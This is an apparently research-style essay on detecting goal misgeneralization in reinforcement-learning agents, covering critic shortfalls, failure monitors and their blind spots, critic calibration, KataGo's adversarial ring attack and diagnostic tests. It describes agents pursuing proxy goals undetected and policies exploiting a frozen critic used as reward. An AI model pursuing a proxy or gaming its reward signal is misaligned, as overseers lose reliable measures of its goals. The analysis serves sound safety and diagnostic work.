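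MIND detected failures much better than it explained them. Its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.991 on simulated tasks with the policy π₀.₅, but its notes gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π₀.₅ failures. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the limit to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover enough stages of the tasks.

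That list doesn't separate wrong goals from lack of skill either. A missing grasp could result from poor aim or from a policy that had learned a different goal. MIND might be able to report a proxy if its list included the right concept, such as "moving towards the wall", but someone would have to suspect the proxy before adding it to the list.

Liang and colleagues test a related ability in models that judge robot behaviour from video. One of their test sets contains runs in which the robot takes an object to the wrong destination or breaks another condition of the task. A monitor that recognizes such runs could supply the missing reward in deployment, but it wouldn't show whether the robot had aimed for the wrong place or had aimed for the right one and missed.

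They also explain that ordinary tests provide little evidence about these cases because a natural sample of runs contains few of them. Suppose wrong goals cause 5% of failures, and a monitor catches none of those but 95% of the rest. It would still catch about 90% of all failures, and its designers could easily conclude that it works.

### When a capable agent pursues a proxy

These monitors would detect little while an agent runs skilfully past a moved coin. The following table applies their signals to such an agent. The entries on action uncertainty come from a direct measurement in CoinRun by Trinh and colleagues, and the rest are predictions.

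| Signal | As the agent passes the coin | Once it is at the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| TD errors from a critic that relies on the wall | Normal | Large negative error when time runs out |
| Spread among several critics | Low if all of them rely on the wall | Low if all of them rely on the wall |
| Unfamiliar observations | High only if the detector's features register the change | May rise, since training never showed the wall without a coin |
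| Uncertain actions | Rarely enough to trigger an alarm | Most alarms occur here |
| Failure score learned from outcomes | Normal until the monitor has learned from similar failures | Normal until the monitor has learned from similar failures |

Even the missing reward might not trigger an alarm designed for a different task. DeepADMR's radios receive a reward or penalty at nearly every step, so a fault produces a run of outliers, whereas CoinRun gives only one reward per episode. Suppose the missing coin produces a TD error with p = 0.0001, and α is again 0.05. The error adds log(500), or about 6.2, to the score. Each normal step subtracts about 2 on average, so the score returns to near zero about three steps into the next episode. With a threshold of 10, the agent could miss every coin without setting off the alarm.

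The engineers could avoid this by giving the accumulator each episode's signed shortfall instead of a number at every step, so that repeated losses add up across episodes. This would make DeepADMR's method close to the proposed test, but the alarm would still come only after the reward had failed to arrive, and an agent that kept falling into pits could also trigger it.

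## How accurate critics are, and how their forecasts fail

An alarm based on the shortfall can also go off when only the critic is wrong. The more often this happens, the less seriously engineers should take the alarm. Nobody seems to have published a count of such cases, but several groups have measured how large critics' errors are in familiar conditions and studied what makes them grow.

### A critic for mathematics problems

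The fullest recent measurements come from Li and colleagues. Their critic forecasts whether a 4-billion-parameter language model will answer a mathematics problem correctly. They trained it alongside the policy for 800 rounds of PPO, on 563,200 responses that a program marked right or wrong. They tested saved versions of the critic on 32 new responses to each of 512 problems.

One of their measures is *explained variance*:

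explained variance = 1 − Var(y − v) / Var(y)

Here y is the outcome (1 or 0), v is the forecast, and Var is the variance over responses. At the start of training the figure was −32, so the variance of the critic's errors was 33 times that of the outcomes. It rose to about 0.55 by the end of training, and the later test gave 0.70. These last two figures probably differ because the 0.55 covers forecasts at every point in a response and the 0.70 covers only the forecast at the last token.

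An explained variance of 0.55 means that the critic's forecasts account for 55% of the variance in outcomes, not that the critic is right 55% of the time. Even a perfect critic scores below 1 when outcomes are uncertain. If a policy solved every problem exactly half the time, the correct forecast at the start of each attempt would be 0.5, and its explained variance would be 0.

The second measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct response has a higher forecast than an incorrect one. It was 0.94 for an early version of the policy and 0.96 for a late one. It fell to about 0.84 when Li and colleagues compared only attempts at the same problem. Ranking those attempts by length, shortest first, gave an AUROC of 0.58.

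Much of the overall AUROC of 0.96 therefore comes from separating easy problems from hard ones. After only 256 tokens of a response, the AUROC was already 0.958, and 99.6% of the variance in the forecasts lay between problems. This doesn't undermine estimates of an average shortfall, because the correct forecast at the start of a response is the policy's success rate on that problem. The weaker ranking within a problem matters when engineers want to know where in a response the loss arose.

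### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures *ranking*, or whether responses with better prospects get higher forecasts. *Calibration* is whether the forecasts match actual results, so that about 70% of responses with a forecast near 0.7 are correct. A shortfall is the forecast minus the return, so it needs calibrated forecasts.

Adding 0.3 to every forecast wouldn't change their order, so the AUROC would stay the same. The explained variance would too, because a constant offset has no variance. But the average shortfall would rise by 0.3. A critic can therefore do well on both of the usual measures and still produce a large false shortfall.

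The saved versions of this critic show how far the two properties can separate:

| Training round | AUROC | Explained variance | Best threshold | Forecasts outside 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.923 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 4% |
| 300 | 0.930 | 0.52 | 1.08 | 56% |
| 800 | 0.960 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 8% |
| 900 | 0.965 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 27% |

The last two rows show that training a critic for longer doesn't necessarily make it better calibrated. Between rounds 200 and 300, the ranking improved slightly, but the best threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones more than doubled. Among responses with forecasts above 0.52, the share that were correct fell from 80% to 54%. A developer who saved the critic at round 300 would probably have found a sizeable shortfall in a policy with nothing wrong with it.

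A baseline from familiar conditions can correct such an offset, but the correction may not carry over to new conditions, as with the KL penalty. For example, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between length and forecast among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. They call this a bias because a policy could raise its score by writing shorter responses without being right more often.

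The correlation alone doesn't show poor calibration. Longer attempts are wrong more often, so a well-calibrated critic that is unsure of the outcome should give them lower forecasts, including those that turn out to be right. Comparing forecasts with results for responses of similar length is a better check. In the shortest tenth of responses, the average forecast was 0.88 and 92% of the answers were correct. Among responses that ran to the length limit, the average forecast was 0.13 and 14% were correct. On average, the forecasts were too low by only 0.04 and 0.01.

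The critic's forecasts can go wrong if length and correctness stop being correlated. Long correct answers had an average forecast of 0.61, and long incorrect ones 0.17. Suppose a new set of problems needs long answers, and the policy gets 92% of them right. If the critic scores them as before, the average forecast is 0.92 × 0.61 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 0.57, and the shortfall is −0.35. An error of this size could cancel out a real loss elsewhere in the log.

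These figures come from one critic, one small language model and one kind of task. The critic took considerable effort to train, so the figures are probably closer to what a good critic can do than to what a critic from an old checkpoint would do.

### Earlier doubts about critics

Older studies found critics to be much less accurate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined agents that learned to control simulated robots. On Walker2d, a task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, the critic closely matched the targets it was trained to predict, even on new data, but its forecasts missed the true values by about 50% on average.

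Both results can be true because the targets were partly based on the critic's own forecasts. Each target was the critic's previous forecast plus an advantage estimate, and advantage estimates usually include the critic's forecasts for later states.

The five-square corridor shows the effect most clearly when λ is 0. For a policy that always steps right, the correct forecasts are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. A critic that outputs half of each would give 3.645, 4.05, 4.5 and 5. On each of the first three steps, its target is 0.9 times its next forecast, which exactly equals its current forecast. Its forecast differs from the target only on the last step, when the policy reaches the coin. In a corridor of a hundred squares, a critic that halved every forecast would still match its targets on all but one step.

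Continued training would eventually correct this, as the error at the last step spreads back to earlier steps. But the policy keeps changing in the meantime, and so do the values the critic has to fit. The 50% is also an average of the errors' size, ignoring their direction, so if some forecasts were too high and others too low, the average shortfall could have been much smaller.

Critics this inaccurate still helped in training. Ilyas and colleagues report that agents trained without a critic earned little more than a tenth of the reward. A developer therefore can't infer from a successful training run that the critic's forecasts are accurate enough to measure a shortfall.

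Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, described critics as still getting stuck in poor solutions and having trouble fitting actual returns. They made randomly altered copies of the critic and searched among them for one that fit better. This improved the forecasts, and the policies learned faster and collected more reward. Some of the inaccuracy therefore came from poor fitting, which better methods could reduce.

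Doubts about critics led many developers of language models to drop them. Li and colleagues cite Kazemnejad and colleagues, who proposed a training method called VinePPO in 2025, for these doubts. Since then, other groups have tried to repair critics by training the output layer in advance, redesigning the critic as a generative model, or relying on it only as far as its explained variance justifies.

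The critic for mathematics problems doesn't have circular targets either, because it was trained with λ at 1, so its target is always the final mark. The 50% error from 2018 therefore isn't a good guide to the accuracy of such critics. It is still a reason for caution about agents trained with a lower λ, such as the CoinRun agents.

### When conditions change

Even a well-calibrated critic can make large errors when the task's rules change. Li and colleagues trained a policy under a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, with a critic that had learned under limits of 8,192 and then 5,120. From the first round, before training had changed the policy, the critic's average forecast was about 0.4 above the share of correct answers. Under the definition used here, that gap is a shortfall of about 0.4, although no fault in the policy's goal caused it.

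They attribute this to responses that no longer resemble anything the critic was trained on. That seems doubtful for the first round, because the policy presumably had no information about the limit and would have written the same first 1,024 tokens without one. The difference was that only 0.7% of responses now finished within the limit.

A second test supports this reading. When Li and colleagues scored only the first 1,024 tokens of responses written under a generous limit, the explained variance was 0.55. Under the real limit, it was −0.49. The critic was probably forecasting fairly well how each response would end if it could continue, but the new limit made that forecast irrelevant.

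Critics can also make confident errors in unfamiliar situations when the rules stay the same. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its value head estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search uses this estimate and the policy head to choose each move.

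The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to play well above the best humans, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker.

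KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a monitor that logged the mid-game forecast would have found that outcomes fell short of it by roughly 0.96 on average. The largest TD error would have come long after the mistakes that lost the game.

A simple explanation is that KataGo's network misestimates the safety of ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed only in whether one stone completed the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels.

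KataGo's failure is more naturally described as a capability failure combined with a mistaken forecast than as pursuit of a proxy goal. KataGo does search for positions that its value head rates as won, and these usually are won in self-play, so someone could call reaching them a proxy goal. But that description would fit any player who misjudges a position. KataGo also achieves nothing recognizable by losing its stones, whereas the CoinRun agent skilfully reaches the end wall. Unlike the retained critic, KataGo's value head helps choose its moves, so an error there directly causes bad play.

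Checking whether several critics agree might not have helped. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the attack and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, a separately trained program.

Training a critic on one kind of unfamiliar episode also gives limited protection, so engineers can't assume that its forecasts will hold on the next kind. After KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a later version. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against that same version running with more search. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes ring attacks that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version and 56% against its May 2024 version.

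### When the policy is updated

Developers often continue to train a policy after its first release, but a saved critic still forecasts the return of the earlier version. The effect is easy to calculate at the start of a response, because the critic has only the prompt as input and its forecast for a given prompt can't change. In experiments by Li and colleagues, ordinary PPO raised the share of training problems solved from 52.2% to 55.8% over 300 further rounds. On a fixed set of prompts, an improvement of that size lowers the average initial shortfall by exactly 3.6 percentage points. An update that makes the policy worse raises the shortfall by the size of the decline, whatever its cause.

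Later in a response, the critic also receives what the new policy has written, so its forecast can partly adjust. Li and colleagues applied the frozen critic to responses from policies at different stages of further training, including the one trained with ordinary PPO. The critic's AUROC showed no significant trend over about 300 rounds in any run that trained normally, but the best threshold varied between 0.33 and 0.64. The updates therefore affected the critic's ranking less than its calibration, but measuring a shortfall depends more on calibration.

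If a critic uses the policy's internal features, another risk is that an update can change those features. No one seems to have tested this directly on critics, but Duan (2026) tested something similar in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two language models to detect, for example, harmful requests or personal information. He then updated the models without changing the classifiers.

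Fine-tuning lowered the classifiers' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did so in only 0.8% to 3.3%. The information the classifiers relied on usually survived fine-tuning in a shifted form. In a smaller set of cases chosen to test repairs, realigning the model's new activity with its old activity fixed all 111 classifiers that needed it, without new labels.

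These classifiers separate two categories and don't forecast returns, so the percentages may not apply to critics, but the mechanism probably does. A developer can avoid this problem by saving a complete copy of the network that feeds the critic, instead of attaching the old value head to the updated policy. The saved critic would still forecast the old policy's return, but its value head would keep receiving the features it was trained on.

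### When a policy trains against its critic

The largest errors arise when a policy learns to raise the critic's output. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) shows how large these errors can get. The policy is a language model that starts from random noise and refines all the tokens of an answer together over many steps. From a partly refined answer, the critic forecasts the probability that a program will accept the final version. Training then adjusts the policy in whatever direction most increases that forecast.

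In one run, they kept the critic frozen while the policy trained on Game24, a task in which the model has to reach 24 using four given numbers. The critic's output is in *logits*, where 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95%, and 80 is indistinguishable from certainty. Between rounds 250 and 1,500, the critic's average value rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate on the same problems fell from 78% to 0%.

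With a frozen critic, the policy's accuracy on separate test problems rose to 49.3% and then collapsed to 0.5%. Giving the critic more training before freezing it didn't prevent the collapse. In an otherwise identical run, Han and colleagues refitted the critic's output layers after every policy update, using recent answers and their true results. That policy's accuracy peaked at 58.2% and finished at 57.5%.

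The errors grow because a frozen critic will overrate some answers, and the policy produces more of those as it learns to raise the forecast. These errors therefore tend to be overestimates, whereas random unfamiliar inputs would make some forecasts too high and others too low.

The same thing can happen when the policy receives the critic's forecast only as a reward. When Li and colleagues tried this with an earlier critic and policy, responses became 73% shorter within 100 rounds, and the gap between the average forecast and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70. They largely prevented this by correcting for length and then giving a yes-or-no reward based on whether the forecast passed a threshold, so that raising it further didn't increase the reward. Even so, after 300 rounds the share of responses that received this reward was about 5 percentage points above the share that were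 correct, up from at most 1 point at the start.

A critic used as a reward is no longer independent evidence about the policy, because a high forecast may only mean that the policy has learned to raise the critic's output. A log of true rewards from the Game24 run would show rewards far below the critic's forecasts, but that wouldn't be evidence of goal misgeneralization, because the policy did what its training rewarded. The fault lay in using a frozen critic as the reward.

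A model can get worse even when the gap between the average forecast and the true success rate stays small. In another run by Li and colleagues, the reward was the forecast corrected for length but without a threshold. The average forecast stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on the training problems for all 257 rounds. But accuracy on one set of test problems rose from about 21% to 29.2% and then fell to 16.2%, as the model began restating its answers dozens of times.

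Ordinary PPO can also push a policy towards its critic's mistakes, though much more weakly, because true rewards keep arriving and training keeps refitting the critic. The strength of this effect depends on λ. At λ = 1, over complete episodes, the critic serves only as a baseline, and its errors don't change which actions training favours on average. At lower values, an action gets credit for leading to a state with a high forecast, even if the forecast is wrong. Other things being equal, a critic saved from a run with λ = 1 therefore provides more independent evidence about the policy's goal than one from a run with a lower λ.

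## Further tests that could separate the explanations

Engineers need further tests to tell whether a shortfall comes from a wrong goal, a lack of skill or a mistaken critic. The three stories from the theoretical example are useful for trying out such tests because the critic forecasts 9 and the mean return is 4 in each, so the shortfall is always 5. In the proxy story, the agent runs for the end wall and picks up a coin only if it lies in the way. In the pit story, the agent heads for the coin but often dies in wide pits. In the sealed-coin story, the agent is as capable as before, but many coins are out of reach.

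### Scoring the same episodes by a proxy reward

Engineers who suspect a particular proxy can write a reward function for it and rescore the logged episodes. A policy that pursues the proxy should earn little true reward but a lot of proxy reward, while one that has lost its skill should earn little of either.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with PPO agents in three maze games, in which a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid:

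- In Cheese in the Corner, the true reward is for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner in training. The proxy reward is for reaching that corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish in training. The proxy reward is for reaching the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the true reward is for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy score is the average number of keys the mouse carries, since it can't use more than three.

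They varied the share of training levels in which the two goals required different behavior, then tested each policy on 256 such levels. With ordinary training, the agents generalized badly until this share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, true return was low and proxy return was high. The same policies still earned high returns on familiar levels, so general incompetence doesn't explain the low true return.

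This is good evidence that the method works when the designers know the proxy in advance, as they did here. In Cheese on a Dish, they even encouraged the agents to follow the dish by repeating its position in six input channels and giving the cheese only one. When each had one channel, the agents were much less likely to follow the dish.

A low true return also needs to be compared with the return that was achievable. In Cheese in the Corner, randomly placed walls make the cheese unreachable in about 7% of the test levels, so even a perfect policy would fail on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used agents trained entirely on levels like the test levels to show how much return was available.

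In the coin game, suppose the proxy reward is 10 for reaching the end wall, and taking the coin still ends the episode. In the proxy story, the agent misses the coin in 60% of levels and reaches the wall in all of those, so its average proxy return is 6. In the pit story, the agent dies whenever it misses the coin, so its proxy return is 0. In the sealed-coin story, 5 of every 9 coins are sealed in a block beside the wall. The agent reaches the wall when it goes up to the block, so its average proxy return is about 5.6. The proxy return can therefore rule out the pit story, but it hardly separates the other two.

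Lack of skill can also produce a high proxy score. An agent that gives up on a coin on a ledge it can't reach and carries on to the wall earns the full proxy reward. Proxy scoring is therefore most convincing in levels where the agent has shown it can make every move the true goal requires.

Langosco and colleagues used a coarser version of this test in CoinRun. They separated episodes in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level from those in which it died or got stuck. However, they counted deaths on levels like those in training and missed coins on levels where the coin had been moved. Counting both outcomes in the same set of episodes avoids this mismatch.

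### Testing for goal-directed behaviour

Engineers can also test whether any goal explains the agent's path better than a "device", a policy with no goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed calculating this from behaviour alone with Bayes' rule, and Langosco and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralization on the comparison.

For a path τ, Langosco and colleagues calculate two averages:

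p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is the weight given to each reward function or device before anyone sees the path. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

They tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each possible goal was a single square. For each goal, they assumed a policy that usually takes the best step towards that square and otherwise moves at random, and they averaged over the rate of random moves. A device was a fixed lookup table that chooses a move based on what lies directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. The results table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means the description fits the path better.

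| What the path imitates | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Success in new conditions | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing path gets the same probability as the two successful ones, because all three head efficiently for some square. The test shows that the behaviour is directed at a goal but doesn't show that the goal is wrong. To identify the goal, engineers have to calculate the probability of each reward function given the path, which is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

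The capability failure was an easy case. Its path consisted of up to 50 random moves, unless it crossed the memorized route. With four possible directions, any particular sequence of 50 random moves has a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The device score of 69 is almost the same, so neither description predicts the path much better than chance.

Real capability failures are often more orderly. The agent in the pit story runs efficiently towards the coin until it dies, so this test would probably classify it as goal-directed. If the coin is beside the wall, the agent's path to the pit fits "reach the wall" just as well as "take the coin". The test would also classify the agents in the other two stories as goal-directed. It can distinguish purposeful behaviour from confusion, but none of these three agents is confused.

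Applying the method to a game played from images would also take a lot of compute. One option that Langosco and colleagues mention is to train an agent for each candidate reward function and see how probable the observed path is under its policy. Their training runs took about 30 GPU-hours each, so testing 100 candidate goals would take about 3,000 GPU-hours. The answer would still depend on which candidates were included and the initial weight given to each.

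### Refitting the critic

Engineers could refit the critic to some of the deployed policy's episodes, then run the refitted and retained critics on the rest. The refitted critic estimates the policy's mean return in the new conditions, so the difference between the two forecasts estimates the average shortfall in each state. A deployed agent may visit each state only once, so it helps that the refitted critic can pool information from similar states.

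The refitted critic would forecast 4 on average in all three stories, but its forecasts for particular levels could be more informative. In the proxy story, they should be near 10 if the coin is in the agent's path and near 0 if it isn't. In the pit story, they might depend on the width of the pits, and in the sealed-coin story, on whether a block surrounds the coin. These forecasts could show engineers which features of a level accompany the loss, if the new critic's network represents those features.

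Such a pattern still doesn't reveal the goal, because refitting makes the critic's forecast match the return, which only measures how much the policy collected. An agent that ignores coins and an agent that can't jump to ledges may both fail whenever the coin is on a ledge, and a correct critic would make the same forecasts for both. Even with unlimited data, the refitted critic could not distinguish between two policies that earn the same return in every state. For instance, in levels with a solid end wall, a policy that always moves right and one that heads for the wall collect the same coins.

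No published study seems to compare a retained critic with a refitted one to diagnose a policy's goal. The monitors and training methods that keep updating their critics do so to improve forecasts.

### Moving the target and the proxy

The most direct way to test whether the policy follows the coin or the wall is to move them separately. Engineers would make versions of the same level in which only the coin is moved, only the wall is moved, or one of them is absent, and record where the agent goes and what the critic forecasts in each.

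If the policy pursues the proxy, its path should change when the wall moves and stay much the same when the coin moves. If it pursues the coin but lacks skill, its path should follow the coin until it reaches something it can't handle. If only the critic is wrong, the policy should follow the coin and take it whenever it is within reach.

The critic's output needs to be recorded separately from the policy's behavior because the two can respond to different features, as the permeable-wall test showed. If the policy ignores the coin, the critic's response to the coin determines how precisely engineers can locate the loss from the log. If the policy follows the coin but the critic follows the wall, engineers should expect false shortfalls wherever the end of the level looks unusual.

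Langosco and colleagues also ran a test of this kind in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, leaving out those where the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it usually followed colour instead of shape. Both "reach something yellow" and "reach a line" fitted the training reward, and only the designers could say which they meant, so the result doesn't show that the agent's goal was wrong.

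The test needs many target positions, because a policy may follow the target in some places and not in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. As the training levels became more varied, or the method of choosing them improved, the agents could reach the cheese in more of these positions. But some agents still earned little reward in certain positions even though they did well elsewhere. An engineer who tried only one or two positions could easily have missed these failures or mistaken one for a general failure.

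Moving an object can also change how hard the task is. If the new position requires a jump that the agent has never made, a miss might reflect a lack of skill. Removing the coin might not separate the explanations, because an agent whose goal is the coin might run right to look for it, just as an agent whose goal is the wall would. It is better to keep both objects in view and put the coin somewhere the agent has already shown it can reach.

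### Replaying from before the failure

If the environment can save and restore its state, engineers can return to a point before the failure and let the same policy continue with a little random variation, force it to take a different action, or hand control to another policy known to be competent. If none of these attempts succeeds, the reward may have been unavailable to any policy from that state. If the competent policy succeeds, the reward was available and the original policy was at fault.

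In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restored each saved state and ran several continuations from it. The policy carried on in some continuations, while in others a fixed script paused the arm, sometimes lowered and opened the gripper, pulled the arm back and returned control to the same policy.

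They ran 4 continuations from each state and increased this to 16 where the result was close. They called a state recoverable if they could be fairly confident that at least half of its continuations would succeed, which with their estimate takes at least 3 successes out of 4.

Of 66 failures examined for one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on a set of altered tasks, only 14 had any recoverable state when the policy carried on by itself. With the script, 33 did, and 34 did when either option could count. The comparison could be repeated without random variation for 61 of the failures. In those repeats, carrying on never succeeded, but the script still produced recoverable states in 31.

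A success after the script is some evidence against a wrong goal, because the same policy completed the intended task once the arm was in a better position. In one example, the robot dropped a block into an awkward place and kept failing to pick it up, which looks like a lack of skill. The other 32 failures remain unexplained. The task might have become impossible, the policy might have lacked skill or pursued something else, or a better script might have worked. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues stress that recoverability depends on the available interventions as well as the state. For a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 out of 51.

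They didn't hand control to a different, competent policy, which would be the more useful comparison. If the proxy or pit story is right, a policy trained on wide pits and scattered coins would succeed from the start of nearly every level of the coin game, but if the sealed-coin story is right, it would fail wherever the original agent found the coin sealed off.

A replay that starts the original policy past the obstacle can separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill, which a competent policy's success doesn't do. In the pit example, engineers could restore the state just before the pit, place the agent on the far side and let the original policy continue. If the policy's goal was the coin, the agent should now take it, whereas a policy whose goal was the wall would run past any coin that wasn't in its way.

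Replays can mislead if they don't restore everything. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states, and the robot's joints followed the recorded movements exactly each time. A stricter check still found a mismatch in the simulated sensor noise, so they corrected it and reran the affected episodes. The choice of which state to test from also matters. When they re-examined 20 failed episodes with more continuations, the script's chance of success rose and fell during 8 of them, so a test from a single state could have missed a chance to recover.

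All of this evidence comes from simulation. Engineers usually can't return a real robot and its surroundings to an earlier state, so they would have to reconstruct the situation in a simulator that may omit whatever caused the failure.

### Estimating regret from the critic

A competent policy's mean return minus the original policy's is a lower bound on regret, because the best available policy would do at least as well as the competent one. Methods that choose training levels by regret need to estimate it without finding a better policy for each level.

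In one such method, prioritized level replay, the program keeps a store of levels, up to 4,096 in experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Sometimes it draws new levels and estimates the current policy's regret on them, and at other times it trains the policy on stored levels and updates their estimates. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret.

Some regret estimates, such as the positive value loss and MaxMC scores, compare the critic's forecast with returns that the agent has achieved. Rutherford and colleagues showed in a robot experiment that these scores can be unreliable, and they conclude that the approximations used in practice correlate with the agent's success rate and not with regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* also describes current approximations as failing to identify challenging levels, a problem that gets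 worse as environments grow.

Leaving out the critic doesn't solve the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated how far the current policy fell short of the best possible return on a level by subtracting its average return from the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was often too low because agents rarely achieve a high return by chance when chests are scarce. With this estimate, the most flexible method of choosing levels did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests in each level, the same method generalized well even when levels that distinguished the two goals were very rare.

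This estimate of regret would have the same weakness in a diagnosis, because it uses only the agent's own returns and can't show that another policy would have succeeded. If the agent always runs past the coin in a level, its highest and average returns there are both 0, so the estimate is 0, just as it is when the coin is sealed off.

### Applying the tests to the three stories

A coin-moving test for the three stories would put coins on open ground in levels with ordinary pits, with the wall in view. Suppose an agent that seeks coins takes 90% of them, as in training, and an agent that ignores coins still hits 40% by accident. The competent policy takes every coin that any policy could reach. The tests then give these results:

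| Measurement | Proxy story | Pit story | Sealed-coin story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average reward for reaching the wall | 6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Whether the path looks goal-directed | Yes | Yes, until the pit | Yes |
| Refitted critic's average forecast | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coins taken on open ground | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Competent policy's return on the original levels | 10 | 10 | 4.4 |

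The coin-moving test can separate the explanations in a few episodes because its levels are easy for any agent that wants the coin. If the agent takes 2 coins in 5 levels, that result is about 43 times as probable under the proxy explanation as under either of the others. The original log couldn't separate the explanations, however many episodes it held.

Combining that test with the competent policy separates all three stories:

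| Original agent on easy levels with moved coins | Competent policy on the original levels | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often misses the coin | Succeeds | Goal misgeneralization |
| Takes the coin | Succeeds | Capability failure |
| Takes the coin | Also fails | Critic-only error |
| Often misses the coin | Also fails | Possibly a proxy goal, but the original levels may also have offered little reward |

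In the last row, the policy may have a wrong goal that didn't cause the shortfall under investigation. To check for this, engineers would have to run both policies on more levels where they know the coin is within reach.

These conclusions depend on the engineers' judgement about which levels are easy and which policy is competent. If the original agent misses the coin on open ground, they should check that it can make the necessary movements for some other reason, such as clearing an obstacle. They can also test its skill by tuning it a little further, as in Shah and colleagues' definition. But tuning can change the goal too, so a policy that quickly learns to take the coin may not have been pursuing it before.

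### When part of the evidence is missing

If nobody can observe the true reward in deployment, engineers can't calculate a shortfall or refit the critic to the intended return. They can still see where the agent goes when they move the coin or the wall, and score logged episodes by a proxy reward if the log contains enough detail. A high proxy score on its own is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the proxy, because an agent that pursues the right goal may also earn one. If a simulator can calculate the true reward, engineers can run the replays there. Otherwise, people can judge a sample of outcomes. Disagreement between several critics, as in the video-streaming monitor of Rotman and colleagues, can help engineers choose which episodes to examine, but it doesn't measure how much reward the agent lost.

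Engineers can't score a proxy that nobody has guessed, but they can search more broadly. In the gridworld, Langosco and colleagues included every accessible square as a possible goal, so their method could identify the old target's position without anyone proposing it. Moving the cheese through 122 positions could also reveal that an agent heads for the corner, since such an agent does best when the cheese is on its way there.

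Another test is to search for levels where the policy has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training methods worked without the proxy being specified in advance. They could find levels that exposed it even when the original training levels included none, provided the program could edit levels freely. Engineers could probably use a similar search to audit a finished policy, but they would need a good estimate of the best possible return to measure regret. High regret could come from a lack of skill as easily as from a wrong goal, and engineers would still have to work out what the levels had in common.

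If training never produced a critic, engineers can fit one afterwards. Rotman and colleagues point out that this requires only a record of the states, actions and rewards from training. It would be better to fit the critic to new episodes of the finished policy on training-like levels, because records from earlier in training describe weaker versions of the policy. Such a critic could supply a baseline for calculating the shortfall, but it might respond to different features from one trained alongside the policy. Moving the coin, replaying the failure and scoring the episodes by a proxy reward don't require a critic.

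### What the retained critic adds

The strongest argument against keeping the critic is that neither column of evidence in the final table uses its forecasts. Without them, engineers could still notice the problem from a fall in the average return, adjust for difficulty by comparing similar kinds of level, and run the tests. A competent policy is also a better reference because it shows what return was available in the new conditions, while the critic only predicts return from what it learned in training.

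A critic-based alarm would also have to beat very simple rules. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured whether stopping and restarting a robot after an alarm saved time overall. A monitor that tracked how long the arm had gone without moving far enough took more time overall than never intervening. A rule that stopped every run at step 168, using no information about the robot, took about as much time as never intervening.

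The best argument for keeping the critic is that it could help engineers decide when and where to run the decisive tests, which take a lot of resources. A good critic already predicts lower returns on levels that are hard in familiar ways, including those with combinations of conditions that nobody thought to group together. Engineers could therefore use its forecasts to find the episodes that went unexpectedly badly.

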